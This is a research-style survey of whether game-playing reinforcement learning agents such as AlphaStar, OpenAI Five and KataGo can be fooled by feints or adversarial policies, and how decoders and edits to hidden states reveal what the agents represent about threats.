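An agent that sends an army toward a base and then turns it away may be feinting, or it may be retreating because defenders have arrived and the attack no longer looks promising. To tell the difference, a researcher could check whether AlphaStar made such approaches more often when it had another force ready to attack elsewhere, and whether it still made them when the opponent did not respond. These checks matter because behavior that looks like a feint may not be one, as with the Pong agent that seemed to feint but was following a fixed routine. AlphaStar could plausibly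 have learned to feint, since DeepNash learned to bluff, but the published evidence is weak.

### Whether learning to feint teaches resistance

In ordinary self-play, an agent that starts to feint soon meets copies of itself that feint in the same way. It should therefore learn to resist those feints, at least when it can distinguish them from real attacks. It may still fall for other kinds. For example, an agent that has practised against feints by ground squads might overreact to a feint with a transport aircraft.

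In AlphaStar's league, the skills of feinting and resisting feints could develop separately. A main exploiter plays only against main agents, so it can learn to feint without facing an opponent that feints back. The main agents may learn to resist that feint without using it themselves.

There is little evidence on whether agents that can feint are harder to fool with feints. In Liu and Peng's AlphaStar-based game, agents that could feint were less exploitable by the paper's own measure, but the test did not record how often they fell for feints. In AlphaStar's January demonstration, two Immortals repeatedly drew one agent's army home. If Park and colleagues are right, some agents in that demonstration could feint, but AlphaStar used a different agent in each game, so the agent that was drawn home may not have been one of them. Nobody appears to have trained two agents that differ only in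 whether they can feint and tried the same feints on both.

### League training in 2026

Recent work outside RTS games supports training against opponents that adapt. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studies six agents that share a resource, one of which may try to take more than its share. An unprotected group scores 6 on the paper's exploitability scale. Training against one fixed adversary lowered the score to 1.90–2.24, and training against a growing pool of learned exploiters lowered it to 1.20–1.51.

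A larger pool of practice opponents does not always make an agent stronger. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, agents that practised against their current version won 43.5% of games against a fixed opponent called Smart, compared with 40.6% for agents that practised against earlier versions. The paper suggests that variety might help more with longer training. Its tests measure strength against fixed opponents, and an agent can improve on that measure while remaining easy to exploit.

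Developers can also add the missing opponents by hand. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent against its own past versions and deliberately flawed players that imitate common human habits. The same approach in an RTS game could include scripted players that feint, so that agents would not have to discover feints themselves. They would still learn only about the kinds of feint the developers had thought of.

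*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) trains an agent against scripted opponents and a self-play league that favours difficult past versions. It evaluates the agent against six opponents that never appear in training. This directly tests how well an agent copes with unfamiliar play, although an unfamiliar opponent may not use deception.

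Even league training can leave agents with exploitable weaknesses, as a fighting-game experiment in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows. Researchers froze trained agents and then trained a new opponent to beat each one. League training helped make the agents more robust against these opponents, but human players could still beat the league-trained agents fairly consistently by staying in a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moments.

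## Opponents trained to exploit a fixed agent

The fighting-game researchers trained opponents against frozen agents, and these opponents learned adversarial policies, which use only legal moves to make one particular agent fail. Such experiments are the most systematic evidence that legal behaviour can mislead a trained agent, because researchers can repeat them thousands of times and change one thing at a time. Most use games much simpler than StarCraft.

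An attacker trained against a fixed agent resembles AlphaStar's exploiters, except that its victim has finished training and cannot adapt. The attacker can therefore treat the victim as part of the game, like the computer-run soldiers in Dota 2, and learn over many matches which actions lead to wins. Researchers then compare the attacker's win rate against the victim with that of an ordinary opponent.

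A high win rate does not prove that the attacker misled the victim, because the attacker may simply have learned to play well. Researchers can check this by hiding the attacker from the victim. If the attacker was winning because of what the victim saw, it should then do worse. Researchers can also test the attacker against other opponents. An attacker that beats a champion but loses to beginners has probably found a weakness in the champion.

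### Robots that win by lying down

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to simulated robots. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The other games were a penalty shoot-out and two versions of sumo wrestling, one with humanoid robots and one with four-legged "ants". Other researchers had already trained the victims through self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each attacker trained for only 20 million. It could play against the victim any number of times but had no access to the values inside the victim's network.

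In You Shall Not Pass, an ordinary blocker won 47% of games. The trained attacker won 86% without standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then blinded the runner by replacing the blocker's position in its input with a fixed, typical starting position. This raised an ordinary blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%, but against the trained attacker, the blinded runner won 99% of games. The runner had been able to reach the line, but had fallen because of what it saw of the attacker's body.

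The attacker had found particular positions that disrupted the runner. Seeing something unfamiliar was not enough, since opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, though they won 30–50% in the penalty shoot-out.

The researchers also built a statistical model of the activity in a victim's network during games against an ordinary opponent, then used it to measure how unusual the activity was against other opponents. The trained attackers produced the most unusual activity, but random opponents came close and rarely won. The measurements therefore show that the victims faced unfamiliar situations, but they don't explain why the victims lost.

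In humanoid sumo, a wrestler that falls over loses, so the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two other victims the attacker did worse than ordinary opponents. Attackers were also much less successful in ant sumo. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker can manipulate only 15 of the victim's input numbers through an ant's joint positions, compared with 24 through a humanoid's. Ants and humanoids differ in other ways too, so the comparison is weak evidence. If the explanation is right, agents in RTS games could be more vulnerable, because an opponent influences their input through every unit they can see.

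Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from nearly 90% to about 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against an ordinary blocker. A second runner, trained against both, kept more of that skill. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new attacker against each retrained runner, and these attackers won at least as often as the original. They won differently, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, so retraining seems to have made the runners harder to confuse.

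### A StarCraft II agent as the victim

In August 2020, Xing, Guo and colleagues presented *Ruling StarCraft Game Spitefully* at the security conference Black Hat. They had applied the method to StarCraft II. *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment.

Guo (2020) calls the victim a "world-class AI bot" in the talk's abstract. The team had trained the victim itself, and it beat all seven of the game's built-in opponents more than 94% of the time. Both sides played Zerg, one of StarCraft's three races, on a small map designed for training agents. They chose from 165 ready-made actions, each combining several basic commands. The victim was therefore a competent agent in a simplified game, far below AlphaStar's level.

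The team changed the attacker's goal because of how StarCraft agents often learn. As well as a reward for winning, these agents received points for killing enemies and collecting resources. One player can gain such points without costing the other any, so an attacker that maximizes its own points may leave the victim alone. Guo and colleagues instead trained the attacker to maximize

V(attacker) − V(victim)

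where each V is that player's expected future reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that peaceful mining would earn both players 10 points, while raiding the victim's workers would earn the attacker 6 and leave the victim with 2. An attacker that counts only its own points prefers mining, by 10 to 6. Under the new goal it prefers the raid, by 4 to 0. To calculate the difference, the attacker must know the victim's rewards during training. Guo and colleagues argue that players can work these out from game statistics, although in a normal match StarCraft hides the opponent's income.

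The new attacker won 98% of games, compared with 31% for one trained with Gleave and colleagues' method. Most of that gap came from the points. When the team removed them and rewarded only the game's result, both methods reached 98%.

A third attacker, which tried only to reduce the victim's reward, never won or drew. The players start in different corners of the map, and by the time this attacker reached the victim's base, the victim had an army big enough to defeat it. According to Guo and colleagues, the successful attacker first gathered resources and built an army, then disrupted the victim's attempts to build one. This is a sensible way to play StarCraft, and nothing they describe involves a feint.

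### What blinding the StarCraft agent showed

Guo and colleagues repeated the blinding test in all five games by setting the victim's information about the attacker to zero. The table shows how often the victim won or drew.

| Game | New attacker, victim sees it | New attacker, victim blinded | Attacker trained by the older method, victim sees it | Attacker trained by the older method, victim blinded |
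|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty shoot-out | 14% | 94% | 45% | 97% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 26% | 98% | 48% | 97% |
| Humanoid sumo | 53% | 67% | 65% | 68% |
| Ant sumo | 86% | 87% | 91% | 95% |
| StarCraft II | 2% | 24% | 64% | 98% |

Blinding the victim protected it in the penalty shoot-out and You Shall Not Pass. In StarCraft II, it hardly helped against the new attacker: most of the improvement came from draws, and the victim still won only 4% of games. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this attacker may have won by playing better.

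Other results support the same conclusion. The attacker also avoided defeat in 92% of games against a second agent that it had not trained against. Another attacker, trained only against a weak victim, beat the strong one in 90% of games. However, the team trained all these agents itself, so they may share a weakness. Matches against the built-in opponents would be a useful check, because losing to opponents that the victim beats easily would suggest that the attacker had found a specific weakness.

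The older method's attacker won far fewer games, but it is better evidence that a StarCraft agent can be misled, because blinding the victim raised the victim's win rate against it from 18% to 65%. Something the victim saw was making it play worse, whether a feint, a raid or an odd arrangement of units.

### Retraining the StarCraft agent

Guo and colleagues retrained the victim on an even mixture of games against the new attacker and ordinary games. Afterwards it avoided defeat in 89% of games against that attacker, up from 2%. Its win rate against an ordinary agent also rose, from 46% to 83%, so it had probably learned to play better in general. A victim retrained against the older method's attacker still lost 96% of its games against the new attacker.

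These tests used only existing attackers, whereas Gleave and colleagues had defeated their own defence by training a new attacker against the retrained victim. In the Black Hat talk, Xing and colleagues were more cautious about retraining. It had failed in the penalty shoot-out, and they concluded that it does not always succeed.

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023), presents a defence with mathematical guarantees for two-player games. The defence tries to move the victim closer to a Nash equilibrium. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a test of it on a small StarCraft II map. The defence worked with one victim and one attacker in a zero-sum game (where one side's gain is the other's loss), provided the defender knew the attacker's agent in advance. A developer preparing for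 an unknown human's feints would not have that knowledge.

### Attackers with a limited view

In a full RTS game, the fog of war also limits what an attacker can see. In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested whether attackers can still find weaknesses when they see only part of the game. They used two simple pursuit games in which the victim controls a team of predators and the attacker controls faster prey. They limited the attacker's view, but their formal model lets the predators see everything.

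Their method trains a separate policy for each number of predators the prey can see. With three predators there are four policies, for seeing none, one, two or all three. Some of these cases are rare. In one test, the prey saw all three predators 65% of the time and no predators only 4% of the time, which left little experience for training the no-predator policy. The method therefore shares experience between similar cases.

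The attack cut the predators' performance to between 52% and 59% of its level against simple prey that changed direction only after collisions. The exact figure depended on what limited the prey's view. In one version, with two prey, three predators and a 25% chance of each predator being hidden, the predators' catch rate fell from 90% to 58%.

The prey did this by fleeing to the edges of the map at full speed in different directions and staying there, dodging any predators that came near, rather than by feinting. The attack worked even when the prey could not see the predators. But predators that followed simple hand-written rules caught the trained prey slightly more often than the simple prey, so the trained prey's tactics evidently exploited weaknesses of the learned predators.

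Five rounds of retraining did not stop the attacks. Ma and colleagues also tried switching the predators between several policies. This made almost no difference when the attacker had practised against all of them, but it usually made the attack less effective, by up to 43%, when the attacker had practised against only a third. An agent in an RTS game could similarly vary its response to raids, but this would offer little protection if opponents could study every variation.

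The experiment shows that a limited view does not prevent an attacker from finding weaknesses. It reveals less about feints, which depend mainly on what the victim cannot see.

### Go programs above human level

Even an agent far stronger than any human can have such a weakness, as research on the game of Go has shown. Go players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker won more than 97% of games against a version of KataGo stronger than any human, although the attacker itself lost to amateurs. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until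 just before the capture. Extra search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

KataGo misjudged whether its own group was safe, although Go has no hidden information. An agent in a real-time strategy game could likewise misjudge a defence even when all the defenders are visible.

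KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The original attacker then almost stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won 47% of games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

| Defence | Result against a newly trained attacker |
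|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, KataGo version from May 2024 | Attacker won 56%, with KataGo examining 65,536 positions per move |
| Nine rounds of alternately improving the attacker and KataGo | Attacker won 81% at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096 |
| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | Attacker won 78% at 65,536 positions per move |

The second defence made this new attack much harder when the search was deeper, but the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely cause.

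No defence published since then appears to have solved the problem. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a way to find such failures with less computation. It searches for situations in which an agent makes mistakes, without training an attacker. In an RTS game, a similar search could try many arrangements of armies and bases to find those where the agent chooses a bad target.

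### Altering the agent's observations

The attackers in these experiments could change what the victim saw only by making legal moves. Other research alters the agent's input directly. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024), a study involving US Army researchers, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues trained agents to command forces on custom StarCraft II maps, then added noise to the agents' observations. They found the agents highly susceptible to this noise.

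An opponent in an ordinary match cannot add noise to an agent's observations. Xing and colleagues point out that an attacker would have to break into the game server. Noise can also produce observations that could not arise from any legal position. How well an agent handles noise therefore may not show how well it handles feints. An agent might resist noise and still send its whole army after two raiders.

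### Which of these exploits are feints

None of these exploits is clearly a feint, meaning a show of attack or strength that draws a response to the wrong place.

| Exploit | Why the victim fails | Is it a feint? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker lies on the ground | The sight of unusual body positions disrupts the runner's movements | No, it shows no attack |
| Ant jumps out of the sumo ring | The rules count this as a draw if the two have not touched | No, it exploits a rule |
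| New StarCraft II attacker | It probably plays better than the victim | Probably not |
| Older method's StarCraft II attacker | Seeing the attacker makes the victim play worse | Unknown |
| Prey flee to the edges | Learned predators handle this escape badly | No, the prey threaten nothing |
| Ring capture in Go | KataGo does not recognise a real threat | No, the threat is real |

The closest example to a feint comes from humanoid sumo, where Xing and colleagues describe an attacker that stayed near the edge of the ring and lured the victim into falling out. The victim went to the wrong place, but the attacker acted as bait and did not pretend to attack. The suspected AlphaStar agents made a mistake similar to the victim's when they crowded into a bottleneck to reach a single enemy unit.

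Xing and colleagues also describe a training goal that could plausibly produce feints. Their program finds the moments when the victim's decision depends most on the attacker's behaviour, and trains the attacker to change its behaviour at those moments in whatever way most alters the victim's next action. In StarCraft, this might happen when the victim is deciding which base to defend, and a squad approaching the wrong base could change that decision.

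To find out whether a trained attacker was feinting, researchers would need a narrower blinding test than the one Guo and colleagues used, one that removes only the approaching squad from the victim's input. If the victim's army then stayed where it was and the main attack failed, the squad had worked as a feint. If the attacker still won just as often, its success had some other cause.

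## What an agent's internal state holds about attacks and defences

An agent can respond badly to a threat that its network has registered, for several reasons, so its play alone doesn't show that it missed the threat. Yet when an agent sends its army into a strongly defended base, people watching often conclude that it has no proper picture of the defences. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) draws this kind of conclusion about AlphaStar from the way it played. In one example, the paper attributes AlphaStar's weak preparation against enemy Oracles to overlooking the danger.

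### Five causes of the same mistake

Suppose an agent's scout sees ten soldiers beside the enemy's north base. The scout dies and the soldiers disappear into the fog. A minute later the agent attacks that base and loses its army. There are at least five possible explanations:

1. The network does not represent the ten soldiers. Its hidden state has lost them, or holds a wrong number.
2. The network represents the soldiers, but the part that chooses actions does not use the information.
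3. The network represents the soldiers and uses the information, but misjudges what will follow. For example, it overrates its own army's chances against ten soldiers on a ramp.
4. The attack was reasonable. After the scout died, the agent saw ten soldiers walk out of the base, and these were hallucinations.
5. The agent could not carry out the right response. The best plan was to keep the ten soldiers busy with a small force and take the south base with the rest, but the agent controls two groups so badly that a frontal attack was its best option.

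Only a missing or wrong representation supports the usual conclusion, but any of the five causes could explain why AlphaStar kept pulling its army back to its base against MaNa. The remedy also depends on the cause, since a better memory would help an agent that had lost track of the soldiers but not one that remembered them and overestimated its own army.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, offer a way to measure part of this. They estimate an agent's belief from its internal activity and then calculate how well its action fits that belief:

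belief–action gap = best expected value under the belief − expected value of the chosen action

In the game with two bases and one army, attacking the empty base earns 10 points and attacking the defended one loses 6. Suppose the agent's estimated belief is 80% that the army is in the north. Attacking the south base is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8 points, and attacking the north base is worth −2.8. An agent that attacks the north base has a gap of 9.6, so its belief cannot explain the choice. If it attacks the south base, the gap is zero, even if the army turns out to be there.

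Okcu and colleagues applied this to a language model navigating a small maze with a locked door. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to act at once and 0.27 after it had written out its reasoning. Its location was harder to read from its internal activity after the reasoning, so a clearer internal representation of the maze does not seem to explain the improvement. The method's main weakness is that they inferred the values from the model's choices. After reasoning, these values predicted only 45% of its choices in new positions, with four actions to choose from. OpenAI Five already has a value function, so researchers would not need to infer one.

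### An experiment with paired positions

Nobody appears to have run an experiment that would distinguish between the five explanations in an RTS game. Researchers could use pairs of positions that have the same hidden army and differ only in what the agent sees. In both positions of one pair, ten soldiers stand in the fog beside the north base, where the agent's scout saw them a minute ago. Nothing else happens in the first position, while in the second, ten hallucinated soldiers walk out of the base in full view, as if the garrison were leaving.

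In each position, the researchers would use a decoder, a small network trained to read a fact out of another network's hidden state, to estimate how many soldiers are at the base. They would then order the attack on the agent's behalf and record the agent's estimate of its chance of winning. Finally, they would record how likely the agent was to order the attack on its own.

The table uses invented numbers to show what each explanation might look like. In each cell, the first number is for the position without the hallucinations and the second is for the position with them.

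| Explanation | Soldiers at the base, from the decoder | Estimated chance of winning after attacking | Probability of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers not represented | 4, 4 | 60%, 60% | 80%, 80% |
| Represented but not used | 10, 10 | 30%, 30% | 10%, 80% |
| Value wrong | 10, 10 | 30%, 60% | 10%, 80% |
| Reasonable decision | 10, 2 | 30%, 60% | 10%, 80% |
| Right response too difficult | 10, 10 | 30%, 30% | 80%, 80% |

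In the top row, 4 is the average number of soldiers at such a base, which is the decoder's best guess when the hidden state gives it no useful information. The hallucinations make no difference to this agent, so they did not cause the deception.

If the agent's estimate of the remaining soldiers falls from 10 to 2, the attack is reasonable only if about two soldiers usually remain when a group walks out like that. If eight usually remain, the agent's belief is wrong and the usual conclusion is right.

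For the bottom row, the researchers would also need to start the better plan for the agent, give back control and count how often it wins. If it wins 25% of games that way and 30% with the frontal attack, the frontal attack was its best option.

The decoder could also give a wrong number when the agent is not fooled. If every departing group of soldiers in its training games was real, the decoder could learn to predict an empty base whenever a group leaves. It would then give a low number even if the agent's hidden state still encoded the ten soldiers from the scouting trip. To avoid this, the researchers should train the decoder on games with both real and false departures. They also need pairs in which the base really is empty, because a decoder that always gives 10 would score perfectly in the example.

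The researchers would have to train a new value estimate that uses only the information the policy has. AlphaStar's own value function was built to use both players' information, so its estimate would reflect the hidden soldiers whether or not the policy did.

Wang and colleagues used similar pairs to study KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones. In one position from a real game, changing the colour of one stone completes or breaks the ring. The change does not affect the score, which groups are alive or the best next moves, yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two positions very differently. Because the true situation stays almost the same, the pair shows that the ring itself causes the misjudgement.

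### How a decoder reads the hidden state

Researchers train a decoder to predict a chosen fact from an agent's hidden state, using records of both from many moments in many games. If the decoder also predicts the fact correctly in new games, the hidden state contains information from which the fact can be inferred.

Early decoders mostly read facts about the present. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) used them on agents that played Capture the Flag, and found that single units in the network responded to facts such as whether an opponent held the agent's flag. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) came closer to the problem of feints. Its agents had to spread out over several spots on a map, and a decoder could read from one agent's network which spots the others were heading for.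 But each agent had developed a preference for certain spots during training, so the group adapted less well when the researchers swapped in partners with fixed goals. An agent may therefore learn to anticipate only the players it is familiar with.

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained decoders to predict future events in Dota 2, such as the destruction of a tower. OpenAI Five's memory is an LSTM with 4,096 units. Training linked actions to memory over only 16 steps at a time, or about two seconds of play, so it was not obvious that the hidden state would hold any information about an attack a minute away.

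For each step of the game, the decoder needs a correct answer to learn from, called a label. Raiman and colleagues calculated it backwards from the event:

y_t = max(γ y_{t+1}, x_t)

Here y_t is the label at step t, and x_t is 1 if the event is about to happen and 0 otherwise. The factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes the label smaller the further away the event is. With γ set to 0.9 for illustration, and events at steps 4 and 7, the labels are:

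| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| y | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

At step 4, the rule keeps the larger of 1, for the event about to happen, and 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, for the later event. The label therefore rises as the next event approaches and ignores those after it. For rewards, such as the points for killing an enemy hero, Raiman and colleagues added the two terms instead, so that several kills would count for more than one.

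The real γ was 1 − 1/900. OpenAI Five acts 7.5 times a second, so an attack 30 seconds away has a label of about 0.78, one 60 seconds away 0.61 and one 90 seconds away 0.47. A decoder's output mixes how likely an event is with how soon it will come, so an output of 0.39 could mean an even chance of an attack in 30 seconds or a certain attack in just under two minutes. Berner and colleagues describe the same predictions in an appendix to their Dota 2 paper and warn against reading them as ordinary probabilities.

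OpenAI's training system processed games in slices of about 34 seconds, so many events happened after the slice ended. In those cases the label was calculated from the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice, which is also how value functions learn. If that prediction was 0.60, the label ten seconds earlier was 0.60 × 0.92 = 0.55.

Berner and colleagues kept the decoders for buildings from influencing the agent's network during training, so any information about tower attacks was in the hidden state for some other reason, presumably because it helped the agent play. They did let the prediction of who would win influence the network very slightly, so it is less surprising that the hidden state contained that prediction.

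### What OpenAI Five's hidden state predicted

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 games that the agent played against itself. They measured recall, the share of events that the decoder predicted, and the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of predictions that were correct. They did this for versions of the agent from different points in training, up to the 56,000th.

Predictions of the team's own attacks on buildings had peaked by about version 10,000, but predictions of the enemy's attacks kept improving until the end of training. Longer training also allowed correct predictions further in advance, and Raiman and colleagues conclude that the agent planned its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

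OpenAI Five kept getting better at anticipating where the enemy would attack long after its own plans could be read from its internal state. This slow improvement matters for feints, but some of it may have come from the agent learning its own habits, since its opponent in these games was a copy of itself or nearly so. Knowing those habits would help much less against a human team.

In the second of two games against the human world champions, OG, the decoders predicted that OpenAI Five would attack a tower at the top of the map. 27 seconds later, its heroes had reached the tower, and the decoders also predicted an attack on a tower at the edge of the enemy base. After another 36 seconds, one enemy hero came to defend that tower, and the decoders stopped predicting a continued attack.

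Berner and colleagues describe two similar moments in the first game. In the first, two of OpenAI Five's heroes attacked a tower, and the predictions that they would help destroy it rose. Human players then chased them away, and the predictions fell to zero. Computer-run soldiers destroyed the tower half a minute later. In the second, all five heroes were attacking a tower in the middle of the map when a few defenders appeared. Most of the heroes left to chase the defenders a fair distance away, and the predictions for those heroes fell.

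The tower in the middle, OpenAI Five's target, fell despite the chase. But a few defenders had drawn most of the team away from a nearly finished attack, as a human planning a diversion would hope. The predictions don't show whether this was a mistake, because killing the defenders might have been worth more than the tower.

In all three cases the prediction fell after defenders arrived. This does not establish that the hidden state held an estimate of how well each tower was defended, because the decoders predict what OpenAI Five's own heroes will do. The prediction would also fall if a hero chased every nearby enemy without estimating the tower's defences. In the paired experiment, these predictions would therefore be closer to the measurement of action than to the measurement of belief.

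A decoder for the defences themselves would need a different target, such as the number of enemy heroes who will reach the tower in the next 20 seconds. This seems feasible, since *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) trained decoders on a poker-playing network to read equity, a player's expected share of the pot when some cards are hidden. But as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out, researchers have to decide in advance which property to look for, and Raiman and colleagues were mainly looking for plans.

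### An enemy that self-play undervalues

OpenAI Five's prediction of who will win shows one way it could misjudge an enemy it can see. In the first game against OG, the estimate fell about five minutes in, after the humans unexpectedly killed three of its heroes. At about 18 minutes, OpenAI Five killed three human heroes in a row and the estimate rose to 95%. When Berner and colleagues replayed the game through versions of an agent from a separate training run, the later versions gave much the same estimates. But both agents had learned from self-play, so they could agree and both be wrong.

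Such an error may appear in how OpenAI Five valued heroes. Its developers used the same prediction to choose heroes before a match, by estimating the chance of winning with every possible line-up. OpenAI Five gave a low value to Earthshaker, a hero who can raise a wall of rock across the map. It had trouble with the geometry of this ability, so Earthshaker did worse than other heroes in its training games.

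A human who uses the wall well is more dangerous than those games would suggest. OpenAI Five could therefore recognise an approaching Earthshaker correctly and still underrate the threat, which in terms of the five explanations would be a correct belief with a wrong value. Berner and colleagues do not report whether this led to a bad decision in a match.

### What the decoders leave open

The hidden state may contain a fact only because the agent has just received it as input. Two heroes walking towards a tower will probably attack it, so a decoder could predict the attack from their positions even if the agent had no plan. To check this, researchers can train a second decoder on the raw input and compare the two. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) made this comparison for 44 facts about simulated football matches. Raiman and colleagues report no such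 comparison, so it is unclear how much OpenAI Five's memory contributed to the predictions.

Even information that the network computes itself may not affect its decisions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in images. In the last layer, decoders could read the count accurately from the parts of the network that represented the objects, but changing those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, changing the same parts altered the answer, although decoders could read little about the count there. Decoding a count of ten soldiers from an agent's hidden state therefore does not show that the count influences its decision to attack, and the count may influence that decision even if a decoder cannot find it.

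Another limit is that Raiman and colleagues measured accuracy only in self-play, where neither side may ever have feinted. A better test of how the agent responds to feints would use games in which a scripted opponent regularly approaches one tower and attacks another. If the predicted probability of an attack on the first tower rose each time and fell only after the second attack had begun, the feint would have created a false expectation.

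Researchers would need to score those predictions carefully, because an agent can prevent a predicted event. Raiman and colleagues show an example in which a hero's predicted chance of dying became high just before it narrowly escaped. The prediction may have been right about what would have happened if the hero had stayed. Similarly, an attack that never comes may have been a feint, or the enemy may have called it off because the agent responded. With a scripted opponent, researchers would at least know which attacks were real.

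### Changing the hidden state

Researchers can test whether an agent uses what its hidden state contains by changing that state and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. Nobody appears to have published such a test with an agent in a full RTS game. The nearest recent work on strategy games does not examine the network's internal state. *CausalXRL* (2026) explains an RTS agent with diagrams of cause and effect between game variables, such as how the agent responds when the enemy builds more heavy units. It then asks people to predict the agent's plans from the diagrams. *SAT-RTS* (2026) extracts tactics from records of game positions and actions. Neither approach could distinguish an agent that has lost track of an army from one that remembers it and attacks anyway.

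Researchers have gone further with puzzles and board games. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent's hidden state is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Decoders given these numbers predicted whether the agent would later step onto a square, and from which direction, far better than decoders given only the board.

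Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the hidden state to make the agent take the long one. A linear decoder has a vector of weights for each possible answer, such as "the agent will never step here". Adding this vector to a square's part of the hidden state makes the decoder give that answer:

g′ = g + w

Here g is the original set of numbers for the square, and w is the vector. The team added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. When they made this change in the network's third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. A similar change to the planned route of a box worked in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for random vectors. The agent evidently used the plans that the decoders had found.

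Changing a network can also reveal why it fails. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examined a Sokoban agent on a 40-by-40 board, far larger than the usual 8-by-8. The agent's plan faded after 10 to 15 squares, and it could not solve the level. When the researchers adjusted the network's weights so that the plan faded less, the agent solved the level. It had failed because it could not hold a long enough plan, which is a failure of representation.

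### A chess network that finds the right move and rejects it

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found the opposite kind of failure in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. They worked out which move its 15-layer network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network would have chosen the winning move if it had stopped at some middle layer, but its final choice was a different move.

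In 97% of these puzzles, the part of the network that predicts results also rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network chose. The winning moves were mostly sacrifices and other forcing moves, but the network usually played quiet ones instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its late layers favoured safe play too strongly. When they altered its internal activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

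This shows that information can be "represented but not used" in a strong game-playing network. An RTS agent might similarly abandon a winning attack because its network gives too much weight to a small threat at home. Observers would then say that it had misjudged the raid, although its internal estimate might have been right. The preference for safety was not simply a defect, however. With the same alteration, the network solved 519 more puzzles in a broader set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

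Chess has no hidden information, and the recent evidence on games that do comes from language models, which learned mainly from text. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had these models play a simple repeated game against an opponent with an unknown strategy. They could decode a fairly accurate estimate of that strategy from the models' internal activity, and the best response to this estimate would have earned more than the models' own play in about 95% of games. When they changed the estimate inside the models, the models' choices moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In a poker game, one model's choices moved in the expected direction only about as often as chance.

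The models' own statements about the opponent were usually less accurate than the decoders. This is a reason for caution about the comparison in *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* between AlphaStar, which writes no analysis, and a language model that describes the enemy in writing. An agent may explain a threat clearly without responding suitably, and AlphaStar may have registered a threat even though it wrote nothing.

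### Applying the test to an army

In the paired positions, researchers could wait until the hallucinated soldiers were out of sight, so that the agent's current input was the same in both. They should then replace only the part of its hidden state from which the decoder reads the number of soldiers, using the same part from the other position. Replacing the entire hidden state would prove little, because it would simply put the agent in the other position. If the partial replacement reduced the probability of attacking from 80% to 10%, the agent was basing its decision on its estimate of the number of soldiers. If the probability stayed at 80%, the hallucinations had probably affected the decision in some other way.

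A negative result would be hard to interpret. Okcu and colleagues tried a similar replacement in their maze-playing language model, and it never produced the intended action. A more extensive replacement, covering the model's internal activity over the last 12 words or word fragments of its reasoning, worked in only 20.8% of cases. They point out that other changes might have worked, so the information may still have mattered.

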